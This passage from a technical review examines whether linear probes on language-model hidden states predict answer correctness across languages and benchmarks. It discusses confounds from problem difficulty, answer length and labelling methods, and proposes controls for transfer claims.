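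| Position | Qwen3-Coder, all pairs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all pairs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 → 0.755 | 0.514 → 0.531 | 0.720 → 0.669 | 0.524 → 0.478 |
| End of the program | 0.895 → 0.795 | 0.620 → 0.627 | 0.864 → 0.673 | 0.781 → 0.623 |
| Just before the verdict | 0.886 → 0.779 | 0.553 → 0.540 | 0.851 → 0.704 | 0.772 → 0.609 |

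In Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem does as well in the training language as one given the program. The problem-only probe's same-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, so the small deviations probably come from rounding differences between runs. Given these deviations, the 0.54 and 0.55 just before the verdict seem barely above chance.

The gpt-oss results matter more for transfer. In the training language, its probes distinguish well between programs for the same problem (0.77 and 0.78). In a new language, these scores fall by about 0.16, while the problem-only probe's score falls by only 0.05. Most of what fails to transfer in this model is therefore information about individual programs.

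### Why verdict probes fail on another benchmark

For verdict correctness, the value probe was the most robust method in Qwen3-Coder under language shift, scoring on average 0.042 higher than the best non-causal method (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). It had no such advantage in gpt-oss. No verdict predictor transferred reliably between benchmarks, and Qwen3-Coder's trained methods scored below 0.5 when transferred from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

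Some of these failures have a simple explanation. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss is a harsh judge, since 80% of its programs pass but it accepts only 45%. From the rates that Campos and colleagues report for one of their three data splits, one can work out what happens to every 1,000 programs:

| Outcome | Verdict | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts a passing program | right | 399 | 253 |
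| Model rejects a failing program | right | 149 | 369 |
| Model accepts a failing program | wrong | 47 | 173 |
| Model rejects a passing program | wrong | 405 | 205 |

On LiveCodeBench, most of the model's acceptances are right and most of its rejections are wrong, so a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.81 just by detecting whether the model is about to answer Yes. The same rule scores 0.47 on BigCodeBench. The actual probe scored 0.83 on LiveCodeBench and 0.48 on BigCodeBench, so it may have learned little beyond which answer the model is about to give.

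Qwen3-Coder has the opposite bias on BigCodeBench, where it accepts 72% of its programs although only 40% pass. Trusting its rejections more than its acceptances gives 0.61 on BigCodeBench and 0.48 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 for the probe trained on BigCodeBench. This explanation doesn't fit the other two transfers, because neither rule works well on their training benchmarks.

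The value probe can't use this shortcut because its score for verdict correctness, |p(Yes) − ½|, is the same for a firm Yes and an equally firm No. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than the causal subspace. The subspace also seems to matter, since value probes on random six-dimensional subspaces reached only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for the learned one. A probe trained and scored the same way on the full hidden state would separate the two effects, but Campos and colleagues don't report one.

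For Qwen3-Coder, EigenScore, which measures agreement between samples, predicted whether at least half of a problem's programs pass less well than average confidence did. EigenScore reached 0.50 on LiveCodeBench and 0.66 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.88 and 0.67 for average confidence.

### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a clearer signal about individual answers, but only on one task. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin trained linear probes on hidden states from all four passes. The task was synthetic logic, in which the model was given a few facts and rules and had to say whether a statement was true, false or unknown. It answered each question four times.

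An earlier version of the study used all the text before the line with the final answer. Kirin then found that 56% of the answers in one set had stated the correct conclusion by that point. The new test uses only the first 48 tokens and leaves out answers in which an automatic check finds a stated conclusion.

| Questions | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Gain from adding hidden states |
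|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (599) | token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.243 |
| Second, harder set (1,164) | token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 |
| Second, harder set (1,164) | token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.053 |

The question features include the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps needed. Adding them to the baseline reduced the gain from 0.153 to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because Kirin also corrected a flaw that had given the baseline almost no weight in the combined probe. The features also include which answer option is correct, so this baseline is stronger than anyone could build for a new question.

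Difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's scores, though. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for other differences between the answers. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion first in 78%. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the rest. It may mainly detect that the model is moving quickly towards an answer, which often accompanies errors on this task. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well on the 73 pairs (75%), so getting this information doesn't require access to hidden states.

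Kirin could not establish the same-question result elsewhere. A probe trained on GSM8K's mathematical word problems got 53% of the pairs right, and one for a related Ouro model got 57%. Both intervals include 50%, the score expected from guessing. Even with labels from GSM8K itself, these probes did not clearly detect a same-question signal, so there is no reason yet to expect a logic probe to find one there.

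### Probes that never see an answer

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, removed a different confound, the length of the prompt. The probe read Qwen3-4B-Instruct's hidden state at the end of 444 LiveCodeBench problems and predicted whether the model's first program would pass. For each number hⱼ in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to the prompt length n and subtracted it:

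h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

The AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. Length therefore explains only a small part of the result, at least as far as its effect is linear.

But a short problem can still be hard. LiveCodeBench labels its problems as easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco doesn't report how well this label alone predicts success. The model also had at most 1,024 tokens for each program, so the probe could partly be predicting which problems need long solutions. The study can't measure anything about individual programs, because it has only one program per problem and the probe reads the model's state before any code is written. It also doesn't test transfer.

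*No Answer Needed* tests whether question-only probes transfer across datasets. It computes mean-difference directions on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tests them on five other datasets. The baselines are "assessors", which are logistic regressions on question vectors from a separate embedding model, and the confidence that each model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models.

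| Test dataset | Direction from TriviaQA | Assessor trained on TriviaQA | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
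| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The assessors match or beat the directions on TriviaQA in most models but transfer much worse to other datasets, except GSM8K. So the hidden states contain information about the model's chances of success beyond the topic of the question. This information can't be the correctness of an answer, because the model hasn't produced one yet.

The researchers suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate directions, but their results don't quite fit this. The trivia direction works well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and fails only on word problems. The models solved just 11% to 44% of these word problems, which come from GSM8K, so they may have been answering without writing out the steps. The results would fit a direction that tracks familiarity, because unfamiliar towns and large numbers are both harder for a model, while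 a word problem can be hard even when everything in it is familiar. The extreme scores also fit. Questions about Darwin and Einstein scored highest among the correctly answered birth-year questions, and questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored very low.

A weak signal explains only part of the GSM8K result. Classifiers trained on GSM8K itself reached accuracies of only 0.65 to 0.67, but those trained on TriviaQA stayed at 0.50. These must be balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong ones), since always predicting "wrong" would otherwise give at least 0.56.

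### Typos, word order and translation

A new task also brings new wording, and unfamiliar wording can make true and false statements harder to separate. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements from four datasets with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order, negation and machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested their probes on the altered text, so the study measures how separable the statements remain, not whether a probe trained on normal text works on altered text.

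Linear and nonlinear probes of Llama 3.1 8B both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. The scores fell as the text became less predictable to the model. They also fell on translations, even though these were about as predictable as the originals. The model's answers when asked whether a statement was true were at least as sensitive to the changes, so the decline isn't only a weakness of the probes.

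Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge relies on superficial resemblance to their training data. A narrower explanation is that some changes make statements harder to understand. A typo in the name of an obscure town could leave the model unable to identify the town, even if it stores the relevant fact robustly. Machine translation can also introduce mistakes that make some statements' labels wrong.

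Negation had almost no effect on the nonlinear probe in this experiment. Its training data contained negated statements, so this agrees with Bürger and colleagues' results. Other rewordings may have more effect, because a probe can't recover a distinction that the hidden states no longer encode clearly. A low transfer score on unusual text is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a task-specific probe on the same text.

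### When the labels depend on length

Answer length can distort the labels themselves. To decide whether an answer is correct, many studies count how many words it shares with a reference answer. A common measure is F1, which combines the share of the reference's words that the answer contains (recall) with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

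Suppose the reference is "Paris" and a model gives two correct answers, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The first has an F1 of 1. The second has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29 and it counts as wrong under the common threshold of 0.5. On these two answers, a detector that only counted words would have an AUROC of 1.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight methods of estimating uncertainty with four models, four datasets and seven ways of labelling answers. Simple length baselines were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or sentence vectors, but came last when another language model judged the answers. The relative performance of trained probes also changed greatly with the type of label.

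Random labelling errors would mostly pull every AUROC towards 0.5, but errors that depend on the same feature as the detector's scores can inflate its AUROC. For instance, the probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. If the labelling rule also tends to mark long correct answers wrong, this probability will seem to detect errors better than it does. A transfer test doesn't remove such a bias if both tasks use the same labelling rule, because a probe that learns to penalise long answers on one task will also look good on the other.

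Language-model judges agreed best with human labels on a set of 450 answers. Azizian and colleagues used such a judge, so length is a less likely explanation for their results. But judges can have their own biases, and Santilli and colleagues recommend checking them against human labels on each new task.

### Controls for a transfer claim

A study needs four controls to show that a probe transfers correctness rather than difficulty, length or surface form. Campos and colleagues come closest to including all four, but they report no length baseline.

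1. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, and report this AUROC next to the overall one. This requires several answers per question and enough questions with mixed results. Kirin's 73 pairs came from only 43 questions, which is why the interval is so wide. The comparison also leaves out every question on which the model repeats the same error, because there is no right answer to compare it with.

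2. Train simple baselines on the same tasks as the probe and test them on the same unseen task. They should include the length of the question and answer, any available difficulty label, and a probe that sees only the question. In one of Kirin's tests, a probe chose a correct answer out of four for 34 of 39 questions, where random choice would have managed 23. A selector that used only length and whether the answer was complete managed 35.

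3. Use labels for the model's own answers, with enough room for the model to finish them. Supplied wrong answers may differ from right ones in style, and Kirin's probes for ranking supplied answers scored only 0.35 to 0.48 on the model's own answers, though in a test with just 16 questions. The token limit matters as well. With at most 224 tokens per answer, 61% of Ouro-RLTT's GSM8K answers counted as correct. With 448, it got 94% of the answers it completed right.

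4. Choose the layer, token position and other settings without labels from the target task. In *No Answer Needed*, choosing the layer separately for each test dataset raised the AUROC of Llama 3.3 70B's trivia direction from 0.84 to 0.98 on simple arithmetic and from 0.50 to 0.63 on GSM8K.
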